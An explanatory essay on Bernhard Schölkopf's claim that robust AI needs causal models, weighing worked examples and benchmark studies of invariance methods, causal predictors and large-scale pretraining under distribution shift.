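# Bernhard Schölkopf's position that robust AI needs causality, and its critics

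## Schölkopf's claim that pattern learning is not enough

Bernhard Schölkopf is a German computer scientist and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Since about 2011 he has argued that a system that has learned only statistical patterns will be unreliable when conditions change or someone intervenes, and that machine learning therefore needs some model of cause and effect. The slogan version is that robust AI needs causality, but his own statements are mostly more careful and do not all make the same claim.

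Schölkopf made his name in the 1990s with kernel methods, algorithms that compare data points using a similarity function (the kernel), which lets them fit curved patterns with the mathematics of straight lines. He came to causality through a friend from his student days, Dominik Janzing. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019), Janzing was working on quantum information in 2004 when he asked Schölkopf to co-supervise a student who had become interested in causality. Janzing joined the Tübingen laboratory in 2007. Schölkopf also recruited Jonas Peters, who had attended one of his summer courses, and the three later wrote a textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017). In 2026 the United Nations appointed Schölkopf to its scientific panel on AI.

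### What the guarantees cover

Most of the theory of machine learning assumes i.i.d. data: examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the same in training and in use. Under that assumption there are real guarantees. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a classic one. Write $R_{emp}[f]$ for the average error of a model $f$ on its $m$ training examples and $R[f]$ for its expected error on future ones. Let $h$ measure how flexible the class of candidate models is (technically, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

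$$R[f] \le R_{emp}[f] + \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(h\left(\log\frac{2m}{h}+1\right)+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

So if there are many examples relative to the flexibility of the class, a low training error means a low error on new data from the same distribution. The inequality has no term for any other distribution, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" outside the i.i.d. setting.

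Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and out-of-distribution generalization is good performance despite that difference. Schölkopf's stock example is a cow on a beach. If the training photographs show cows in fields and almost never on sand, a vision system can learn that sand is evidence against a cow. This is true of the training photographs, but the system may then miss a cow on a beach. Schölkopf credits an older story of the same type with drawing him into the subject around 2009 or 2010. In that story, a neural network learned to classify tanks by the weather or the time of day because of how the pictures were collected. The weather is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the target in training through a relation that can fail under distribution shift.

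Schölkopf calls the tank story an urban legend and presents the cow example as something that "may" happen, so neither is measured evidence. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) cites a documented case in which socio-economic conditions in clinics in Thailand reduced the accuracy of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease.

### Watching and acting

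In the cow example the world changed by itself, but in Schölkopf's other examples the system or its user changes it. Alice searches a web shop for a laptop rucksack, and the shop recommends that she also buy a laptop. She presumably owns one already, so the recommendation is silly. The association between the two purchases is real, but it is symmetric, since knowing that a customer bought a laptop reduces the uncertainty about the rucksack by exactly as much as the reverse. It does not capture the causal direction, which is that owning a laptop makes people want the rucksack, and hardly the other way round. A recommendation is an intervention, which means an action that sets a variable or changes how it is produced, rather than just observing it. The shop's purchase records came from customers who had not yet been shown such recommendations.

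A cleaner, made-up example has two genes whose activity shows the same strong positive correlation with some trait. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. If a biologist knocks out gene A, forcing its activity to zero, the trait is reduced, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causality, $p(Y \mid B=0)$ describes the trait in organisms that happen to have gene B inactive, while $p(Y \mid do(B:=0))$ describes it after someone has switched B off. The second expression is equal to $p(Y)$, the trait as it was before the intervention, whereas $p(Y \mid do(A:=0))$ is not. The biologist could not have worked out from the correlations alone which gene was the cause.

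Would a larger dataset settle it? For two variables, no, and the storks show why. In European countries the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, imagine politicians asking whether more storks would mean more babies, and being told that the i.i.d. assumption does not cover this. Some invented numbers make the problem exact. Suppose that of 100 regions, 40 have many storks and many births, 40 have few of both, 10 have storks without births and 10 have births without storks. Three different worlds produce this table:

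- Storks bring babies. Half the regions have many storks; births are high in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest.
- Babies attract storks. The percentages are the same with the roles swapped.
- Neither affects the other, and both depend on economic development, which is low in half the regions. Low development tends to go with many storks and many births, high development with few, and each of the two follows this rule about 89% of the time, independently of the other.

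Data from another million regions would only confirm the proportions. The right policy advice differs between the three worlds even though their data are identical. If a government fills every region with storks, births will be high in 80% of regions in the first world but will stay high in only 50% of regions in the other two.

The three worlds are indistinguishable without further assumptions, and much of Schölkopf's work with Janzing and Peters concerns assumptions that can help tell them apart. With three or more variables, patterns of independence among them can rule out some causal graphs. Even with two, suppose the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Then, except in special cases such as a straight line with Gaussian noise, the data will fit that description in only one direction, so the assumption about the noise makes it possible to identify the cause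 when the correlation alone does not.

### Models that can answer the question

The tool that Schölkopf uses for all this is the structural causal model. It is a graph of variables in which each variable is computed from its direct causes and an independent noise term:

$$X_i := f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\ U_i)$$

The sign $:=$ marks a one-way assignment, so one cannot rearrange the equation to solve for the cause. To model an intervention, one replaces the variable's assignment with the chosen value and leaves the other assignments unchanged.

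Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through a small example in which $X := U_X$ and $Y := 3X + U_Y$, where both noises are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Intervening to set $X$ to 1 gives a $Y$ that scatters around 3. Suppose instead that someone has observed $X=2$ and $Y=6.5$ and asks the counterfactual question of what $Y$ would have been had $X$ been 1. The noise $U_Y$ in this instance must have been 0.5, so the answer is exactly 3.5. A causal graphical model, which has a causal graph and probabilities but no functions, can handle the intervention but not the counterfactual, because it does not specify how $Y$ depends on the noise.

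Schölkopf arranges these models in a table adapted from the 2017 textbook. The table appears with the same entries in the 2019, 2021 and 2022 papers. Its physical models are typically differential equations.

| What the model can do | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on i.i.d. data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predict under shift or intervention | no | yes | yes | yes |
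| Answer counterfactual questions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Give physical insight | no | ? | ? | yes |
| Be learned from data | yes | ? | ? | ? |

The table's "no" for statistical models under shift or intervention is the most categorical statement of his position in these texts, and taken literally it is too strong. A statistical model can still work after a shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011) describe such a case in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*. When the inputs are causes of the output and only the mix of inputs changes, the relation between input and output should stay the same, so an ordinary model of that relation remains usable, though with limited data it may fit badly where training inputs were scarce. The "no" is defensible if it means that users cannot tell from a statistical model alone which shifts it will withstand. That reading concerns the grounds for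 trusting such models, and the table has no evidence on the separate question of how often they fail in practice. The question marks in the last row are also an important concession that nobody is sure how to learn the models with the desirable properties.

### Three claims under one slogan

The phrase "causality is needed" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

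**Reading A** is that data from one fixed distribution do not determine the effects of interventions. The stork example is enough to prove this, given the condition about assumptions.

**Reading B** is the engineering thesis that builders must put causal structure into a system to make it robust. It does not follow from A, because a builder might instead collect data from many environments (different places, times or experimental settings), and A does not cover such data.

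**Reading C** is that any robust system ends up containing causal knowledge, however it was trained. If a network learned that knowledge on its own from varied data, that would be consistent with C but would show that B is false.

Schölkopf's early claims for causality were modest. In December 2011 he gave the Posner Lecture, an invited talk at the leading machine learning conference. In the abstract, *From kernels to causal inference* (Schölkopf, 2011), he offered "some initial thoughts" on how learning could benefit from causal methods. He and Janzing had drafted the accompanying paper in a week. They claim that in many situations "a causal model can be more robust under distribution shifts" than a purely statistical one. They consider only two variables, with no hidden common cause and a known causal direction. They also rely on an early form of what became the independent causal mechanisms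 principle, the assumption that a system's mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another. In the 2012 conference version, Schölkopf and colleagues write that knowing the causal structure "may facilitate some approaches" to a problem and exclude others, and add that they prove no theorems. Because of the stork passage, these early texts support reading A. On reading B, they claim only that causal knowledge can help a builder, which is much weaker than "must".

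The strongest wording comes from the 2017 textbook, at least as Schölkopf and colleagues reported it in 2021. They list common remedies for fragile models, including data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and pretraining (training a general model on a very large, varied dataset before adapting it to tasks). They then write that "it has been argued" that such fixes may not suffice and that generalizing well beyond i.i.d. data "requires learning not mere statistical associations between variables, but an underlying causal model". They cite the textbook for this, so Schölkopf is citing his own work despite the impersonal phrasing. Read literally, the sentence supports reading C, that the system must have *learned* a causal model, by whatever route. The doubt about pretraining brings it closer to reading B, while the textbook's table supports reading A.

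Schölkopf's claim had become more ambitious by the 2019 essay, where he argues that the hard open problems of AI are "intrinsically related to causality" and that links between the two fields are "crucial if we want to make progress" on them. This leans towards B, although in the same introduction he promises only that causality "can make a substantial contribution". The essay also includes the rucksack and stork examples, but they establish A.

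Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, co-authored the 2021 paper. Schölkopf recalls that Bengio had wanted to use deep networks to separate the underlying factors of variation in data, that Schölkopf kept insisting this was a causal question, and that their opinions then converged. The paper seems to reflect that convergence. Its section on machine learning ends by saying that joining deep learning to causal methods "may be a necessary step" towards versatile AI. This is a more tentative version of reading B, and the goal is now versatility, which requires more than robustness. The paper also discusses the proposal to train one huge model on everything, without dismissing it.

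The 2022 paper, written for the International Congress of Mathematicians, is the most hedged of the later texts. In its abstract, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "progress may require advances in our understanding of how to model and infer causality". When discussing the two genes, they explain that they do not mean "that causal insight is always required", because either gene remains a good predictor for someone who only wants to predict. The gene argument therefore supports only reading A. Towards the end they concede a little more of reading B, allowing that a model can have some non-causal parts if it has to handle only some of the possible interventions.

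The same closing section contains the clearest statement of reading C. If the world consists of mechanisms that recur across many tasks, a system with limited memory and data benefits from reusable parts that play the roles of those mechanisms. In 2019 Schölkopf had written that this "could produce a bias" towards models that share some of the world's structure. Three years later the wording was that the search for versatile and compact models "would then automatically produce a bias" in that direction. The argument depends on the world being modular in the right way, and the paper reports no experiment that measures how strong the bias is. But the bias would come from the need for compact models that handle many tasks, so no engineer would have to draw the causal graph first.

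## How causal mechanisms could make predictions robust, and when they do

Schölkopf's case for robustness also rests on the assumption of recurring mechanisms, and he illustrates it with weather stations. Suppose a dataset lists the altitude $A$ and the average annual temperature $T$ of each station. The two are correlated because altitude affects temperature. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

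$$p(A,T)=p(A)\,p(T\mid A)=p(T)\,p(A\mid T)$$

For altitude $A$ and temperature $T$, the factorizations $p(A)\,p(T\mid A)$ and $p(T)\,p(A\mid T)$ are both correct for any one country. But Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, so $p(A)$ changes between them, while the physics that makes high places cold stays the same. Schölkopf therefore expects $p(T\mid A)$ to be similar in the two countries, but doesn't expect the same of $p(T)$ and $p(A\mid T)$. A model trained in one country to predict temperature from altitude should still work in the other, but one that predicts altitude from temperature may not.

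With more variables, the factorization that follows the causal graph is

$$p(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i\mid \text{direct causes of } X_i)$$

Each factor describes one mechanism, the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. Under the independent causal mechanisms principle, changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. Schölkopf uses the Beuchet chair to show that the principle can fail. In this optical illusion, two separate objects look like a single chair from one spot. Vision normally relies on objects being arranged independently of where the viewer stands, but these were arranged for a viewer at that spot.

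Robustness also requires the assumption that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis. If it holds, a causal model needs few changes in a new setting, whereas a single changed mechanism can alter many factors of a non-causal factorization at once. How often it holds is an empirical question. Even in the weather example, $p(T\mid A)$ would also change if someone added stations in Norway, because the model omits latitude, which affects temperature.

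To get a guarantee from all this, one has to state which changes are allowed. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be a set of distributions that a model $f$ might meet in use. Its worst-case risk is the highest expected error over that set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{error of } f]$$

Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that interventions of any strength on variables other than the target can produce. Suppose also that the inputs include all the target's direct causes and that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target. Then no model has a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor, which uses only those direct causes.

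### A small example with numbers

Let $X_1$, $U$ and $V$ be independent with mean 0. $X_1$ and $U$ have variance 1, and $V$ has variance 0.25. The structural causal model is

$$Y := X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 := Y + V$$

$Y$ could be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ an exposure that causes it and $X_2$ a symptom. Empirical risk minimization, the ordinary training method, minimizes average error on the training data. With plenty of data, it gives the predictor $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$. The error is $0.2U-0.8V$, with a mean square of $0.04+0.64\times0.25=0.20$. The causal predictor does not use the symptom and predicts $X_1$. Its error is $U$, with a mean square of 1, five times as large.

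| What changes after training | Ordinary training | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 1 |
| The distribution of $X_1$, in any way | 0.20 | 1 |
| The variance of $V$ rises to 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| The variance of $V$ rises to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ becomes $-Y+V$ | 5.96 | 1 |
| $Y$ becomes $-X_1+U$ | 0.36 | 5 |

When only the distribution of the cause changes, as altitudes do between Austria and Switzerland, neither predictor gets worse and the ordinarily trained one remains more accurate. If the symptom becomes noisier, the ordinarily trained predictor is still more accurate until the noise variance reaches six times its original value. The causal predictor is far better when the symptom's relation to the target reverses. It is far worse when the target's own mechanism reverses, a case the guarantee does not cover, because it relies entirely on that mechanism.

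The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error. If someone fixes $X_2$ at a value $c$, any predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has mean squared error $(1-a)^2+1+b^2c^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ grows unless $b=0$. With $b=0$, the error is smallest when $a=1$, which gives the causal predictor.

But this argument requires $c$ to be unlimited. If the only possible change is a rise in the variance of $V$ to at most 1, the predictor $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$ has a worst-case risk of 0.5, compared with 0.68 for ordinary training and 1 for the causal predictor. For any finite ceiling $v$ on that variance, the best mixture has a worst-case risk of $v/(1+v)$, which is always below 1. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, likewise argue that causal predictors are too conservative when interventions are moderate, because they protect against arbitrarily strong ones.

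### Unlabelled data and exoplanets

Schölkopf's best evidence for the independence principle is a prediction about a different problem, semi-supervised learning, in which a system has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are causes and the label is their effect, the principle implies that this distribution contains no information about the mechanism, so extra unlabelled inputs should not help. They can help in what Schölkopf calls anticausal learning, where the inputs are effects and the label is their cause.

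For example, suppose a cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its effect is its square. The effects pile up near 0, where the squaring function is flat. Their density is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is the slope of $\sqrt{y}$, the function that recovers the cause from the effect. Someone predicting the cause can therefore learn about the right function from unlabelled effects alone, but someone predicting the effect learns nothing about it from unlabelled causes, which would be evenly spread whatever the function was.

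Schölkopf presented the prediction in his 2011 lecture. He reports that a later meta-analysis of published benchmark studies supported it, and that the conference then narrowly accepted the 2012 paper. The prediction was a real test of the theory, because ordinary learning theory gives no special role to the causal direction. However, the test depended on someone's judgment of which benchmark datasets were causal and which were anticausal. The result is evidence about whether mechanisms carry information about one another, but it does not measure how well any model performs under distribution shift.

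The other success is in astronomy, where NASA's Kepler space telescope searched for planets by measuring the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. This dimming is often orders of magnitude smaller than the instrument's errors. Schölkopf and collaborators at New York University noticed that stars light years apart shared the same noise patterns. The stars could not be influencing one another, so the common cause had to be the telescope. Their method predicts each star's brightness from the brightness of many other stars and subtracts the prediction, which removes the instrument's contribution and leaves the star's own signal. After a mechanical failure made Kepler's errors much larger, the method helped find 36 planet candidates, of which astronomers later validated 21.

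In this case, the researchers used a causal argument to choose which regression to run, and the planets they found are real. But they knew the causal structure from physics, and their task was to remove noise. The result supports the modest version of Schölkopf's claim, that causal knowledge can help someone build a model, but it offers little evidence on whether causal predictors work better in new settings than ordinary ones.

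### Tests of invariance methods and causal predictors

Nobody has labelled which features in a photograph are causes, so a system has to find the stable ones itself. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors proposed in 2019, looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment, in the hope that this representation will keep only stable features. In the worked example, the best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 whatever the symptom does, while the best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together depend on how the symptom behaves.

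Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM, then ran the test that most weakened the case for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time (sketches, say, or one camera location), trained on the rest, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains and IRM 66.0%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. They had given every method a large network and strong data augmentation on most of the datasets, and they suspect that this explains much of ordinary training's success.

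In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in two domains and the opposite label in the third, much like the symptom that reverses its meaning. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on it and IRM 51.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned the algorithms' settings on the hidden domain, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. So IRM could produce a much better model, but the training domains weren't enough to identify it.

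*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows theoretically how IRM can fail. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment and inputs that mix stable features with $d_e$ features whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the ideal predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments, and otherwise it relies on unstable features. An image could easily have more unstable features than there are environments available for training. For non-linear mixing, the paper proves that there is a model that nearly optimizes IRM's objective and looks almost identical to the ideal predictor on the training environments, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from them. Where the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that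 training with IRM would find this model.

Flaws in the search for causes could explain all of those results. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), avoid the search by picking the causes by hand. Their critique is also the most closely connected to Schölkopf. They cite his 2017 textbook for the expectation they test, and Hardt is a director at Schölkopf's institute, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation News* (2024).

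They used 16 classification tasks on tables of personal data covering health, employment, education, benefits and politics, each with a natural split into domains. They sorted each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome, after consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added obesity and diet, which may be both causes and consequences of diabetes. High blood pressure was classed as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features.

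In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature had the best accuracy, within error bars, both inside and outside the training domain. In 7 tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. The causal models had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where they always predicted the majority outcome. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where this was possible. IRM and four other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks that allowed the comparison.

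The strict causal sets were sometimes tiny. The set for predicting hospital deaths had 5 of the 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models trained on causal features did little more than predict the most common label. That weakness explains some of the gap, but not the improvement from adding effects. Nastl and Hardt also removed and added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Hardly any subset beat the full set, and the exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study.

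### The defence, and what it costs

Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions probably fail in their data. Defenders of causal methods can build on this point.

They can say that the shifts were too mild. In the worked example, the symptom's noise has to grow sixfold before the causal predictor does equally well, and in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations the shift also has to be strong. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for a benchmark to be informative about causal methods. Roughly, the spurious correlations must reverse or weaken enough in the new domain. Average scores can also hide the cases that matter. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) warns of this and points out that five of the usual image datasets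 have only four or six domains each, too few to compare performance in the tail of bad outcomes.

Causal ideas do better in tests that focus on hard cases. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ordinary training gets 21.1% of labels right in the reversed-colour domain of Colored MNIST, where guessing would get about 50%. IRM gets 21.5%, and a method based on the causal notion of a direct effect gets 59.9%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a causally motivated method that is only competitive on average but beats every baseline in the worst domain.

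Shen and colleagues tested a compromise between ordinary regression and the causal predictor. Their method penalizes differences in error between training environments, and a stronger penalty moves it closer to the causal predictor. They trained it on the activity of ten genes in human cells, using unperturbed cells and ten experiments that each disrupted one of those genes, and tested it on experiments that disrupted other genes. On the 50 test experiments where ordinary regression had done worst, strengthening the penalty reduced the error, especially the largest errors. Choosing those 50 favours any robust method, but they are also the cases a worst-case guarantee is meant to cover. The method also improved on ordinary regression for patients from a Boston intensive care unit after training on data from other American hospitals, though the test included only 67 patients.

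The other defence is that Nastl and Hardt picked the wrong causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the original study's plots for three tasks where the causal models had trailed badly. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while many non-causal features barely changed. If the features labelled causal were the complete causes, with no hidden common cause, their relation to the target should have been stable. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables interfered. They add a simulation in which the causal predictor does better once the influence of the other features flips sign. However, their formula computes the target from those other features, so as a structural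 equation it makes them causes too. The flip would then change the target's own mechanism, a case the guarantee does not cover.

A third possibility, which Machlanski and colleagues do not pursue, is that the causes were right but the mechanism itself differed between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of small classes, which may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. This case corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the causal predictor does worst.

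Both defences are fair, but they narrow the claim. If causal predictors do better only under large shifts, someone has to judge whether protection against those shifts justifies the extra error at other times. In the worked example, the causal predictor's squared error is 0.80 higher when nothing changes. If the only danger is that the symptom reverses, the causal predictor has the lower average error only when the chance of a reversal is above about 14%. A hospital that cannot tolerate a single disaster may still choose the causal predictor at a lower chance, but it needs some reason to think that the symptom could reverse and that the disease mechanism will not.

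The second defence creates a bigger problem for Schölkopf's position. If researchers using the medical and social science literature cannot identify the causes of income or diabetes well enough, most users of machine learning will not manage it either. Causal discovery algorithms have been little help so far. Nastl and Hardt tried three standard methods, of which the first found any causes in 4 of 14 tasks, the second in 1 of 14 and the third in 1 of 6. Developers could instead test directly which features stay stable, as Machlanski and colleagues suggest the original study should have done, but they would then be selecting features for their stability, and causality would only be a reason to expect that stability.

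Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) show in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the best stable predictor can use more than the causes. In their toy model of skin cancer, two causes and one symptom shift by an amount $t$, while a second symptom keeps its mechanism. Whatever $t$ is, a model that uses only the causes has an error of 1, and one that adds the stable symptom has an error of 1/2. A model that uses all the features has an error of $1/3+t^2/9$, which is lower than both as long as $t$ is below about 1.22. Kostin and colleagues also point out that no amount of data from the training environments can establish which features will stay stable in a new environment. That requires outside knowledge of the causal graph and of what will shift.

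Another option is to use a few labelled examples from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that if two candidate models differ in error there by $\Delta$, choosing reliably between them takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ labelled examples, on top of a minimum that depends on the number of features. With substantially fewer, no algorithm can reliably match the better model. A large shift makes $\Delta$ large, so the situations where causal knowledge is most valuable are also those where the fewest labelled examples are needed to choose between the models.

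## Whether larger models and more varied data can do the same

A developer could train a model on so many environments beforehand that few would be new to it, instead of waiting for labelled examples from each new environment. Schölkopf and colleagues consider this in their 2021 paper, where they ask "Why can't we just train a huge model that learns environments' dynamics" from data that includes all possible interventions.

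They reply in part that nobody can check in advance whether the data are diverse enough, and that if they aren't, the worst-case error on unseen shifts may still be arbitrarily high. They also argue that a learner that uses correct causal assumptions should do better than one without them. They add that people will want to use even a very successful model in places whose dynamics are similar but not identical, and that this should be easier if the model's knowledge comes in separate, reusable parts.

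They accept that, in the short term, bigger models and datasets can often beat the benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalization. Elsewhere in the paper they treat pretraining as a rough way to lower worst-case risk, which works only if the data are "sufficiently diverse to contain information about other distributions" that the model may meet. This concession considerably weakens reading B, the thesis that builders must put causal structure into a system. The remaining dispute is about whether anyone can know that the data are varied enough, and how much is lost by doing without the causal assumptions.

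### More data and different data

In the disease example, an exposure $X_1$ causes a disease of severity $Y$, which causes a symptom $X_2$. If half the training data come from hospitals where $X_2=Y+V$ and half from hospitals where $X_2=-Y+V$, the symptom's relation to the disease cancels out in the pooled data. Ordinary training then produces the causal predictor, with a weight of 1 on $X_1$ and zero on $X_2$, without being given any information about what causes what.

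If 90% of the data come from the first kind of hospital, ordinary training instead produces roughly $0.60X_1+0.50X_2$. More data in the same proportions will only make the estimates of those weights more precise.

| Predictor | Error where $X_2=Y+V$ | Error where $X_2=-Y+V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, equal mix | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary training, 90/10 mix | 0.32 | 3.10 |
| A model that can tell which environment it is in | 0.20 | 0.20 |

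If the hospitals are labeled by kind, minimizing the larger of the two errors gives the causal predictor, whatever the proportion of each kind. The model in the last row of the table does better still. It adds the symptom in one kind of hospital and subtracts it in the other, so it uses information that the causal predictor ignores. It may not need labels, because the correlation between exposure and symptom is +0.67 in one kind of hospital and −0.67 in the other. A couple of dozen patients of unknown severity would usually be enough to tell which kind a hospital is.

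So varied data can lead to a better predictor than the causal one. But a model trained on that data can fail in a third kind of hospital, where the symptom behaves normally and the disease mechanism is reversed, so that $Y=-X_1+U$. If the noise is normally distributed, exposures and symptoms there look exactly as they do in the hospitals with the reversed symptom. The model will subtract the symptom when it should add it, and its error will be 7.40. Its users could not have foreseen this from the training data, which is what Schölkopf and his co-authors mean by an untestable assumption. The causal predictor also does badly there, with an error of 5, because it relies on its own untestable assumption that the disease mechanism does not change.

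### The case for scale

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, then plateaus and can hold back progress. The methods that won used search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He wants researchers to stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He doesn't mention causality, but causal graphs seem to belong on that list.

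This is compatible with the claim that correct assumptions should help a learner, because a correct assumption saves data, and the saving matters less as data become plentiful. Correct assumptions are also hard to find, as Nastl and Hardt's trouble with the causes of income and diabetes suggests. Sutton's examples are weak evidence about robustness, however, because the rules of chess and Go don't change between training and the match. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and certain kinds of invariance, so they retain some built-in structure.

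Computer vision offers a more direct test. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when researchers tested them on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the same test. CLIP lost 6, an improvement that years of work on special robustness techniques had not achieved.

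Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, studied why CLIP is robust to shifts in data. Because more accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, they measured robustness as how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeded what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. To test whether captions mattered, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels. The model trained on captions was no more robust. Earlier work had ruled out training set size, because randomly shrinking a training set lowers a model's accuracy but leaves this measure unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the greater diversity of the training images.

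That is the condition in the pretraining concession, and CLIP seemed to meet it. But a diverse dataset might help only because it contains examples similar to the test data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* From about 200 million training images, they removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a set of test sketches than anything in ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would have scored about 14%.

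A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead author, overturned much of that conclusion. It found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset still consisted of sketches, paintings and other renditions. The earlier experiment had removed, for example, sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches, but left plenty of other drawings. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out, and it scored 17.8% on renditions. Replacing 13 million of those images with renditions raised that score to 40.8%, with almost no change on photographs.

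On most rendition tests, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on an ordinary web sample of the same size, and increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million images hardly changed this ratio. There was some transfer, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Still, the persistent gap is the best evidence in vision for Schölkopf's worry about diversity. The reason CLIP does well on sketches matters a great deal to anyone who expects conditions that nobody has photographed, though not to someone who only wants to classify sketches.

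In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also tested the amount of data separately from its variety. They trained networks to recognize two properties of an object, such as shape and colour, and tested them on combinations missing from training. Extra images of the same combinations didn't help, but more shapes, colours and combinations did. With enough variety, an ordinary network came to represent each object as the sum of a part for its shape and a part for its colour. They prove that a network with this structure needs only two combinations per shape or colour to recognize all the others.

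Schölkopf and his co-authors took the value of reusable parts as a reason to work on modular designs, but here the parts appeared in a standard network because of the data. The parallel is loose, since shape and colour aren't causal mechanisms. CLIP and another large pretrained model did better than chance on similar tests but were far from perfect. Even a dataset of 400 million captioned images has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

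In tables of business data, adding more training data of the same kind can worsen predictions on data that differs from it. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, took eight real tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, and increased the training data from 10,000 rows to around ten million. More data usually improved predictions, including under natural shift. On several tasks, though, from about a million rows onward, neural networks tuned on data like the training set kept getting better on such data but got worse on shifted data. Tuning them on a sample of shifted data mostly prevented this. Pretrained tabular models read the training rows as context. Adding the shifted sample to that context improved their predictions, but under stronger shifts they still got worse as the training set grew.

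Larger models are no more dependable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark that degrades images in various ways, found that the robustness of vision-language models does not simply rise with their number of parameters. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger models of one type did better under distribution shift on satellite images and online comments, but on tissue slides from new hospitals, a small model clearly beat one 5.5 times its size.

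### Learning from other people's experiments

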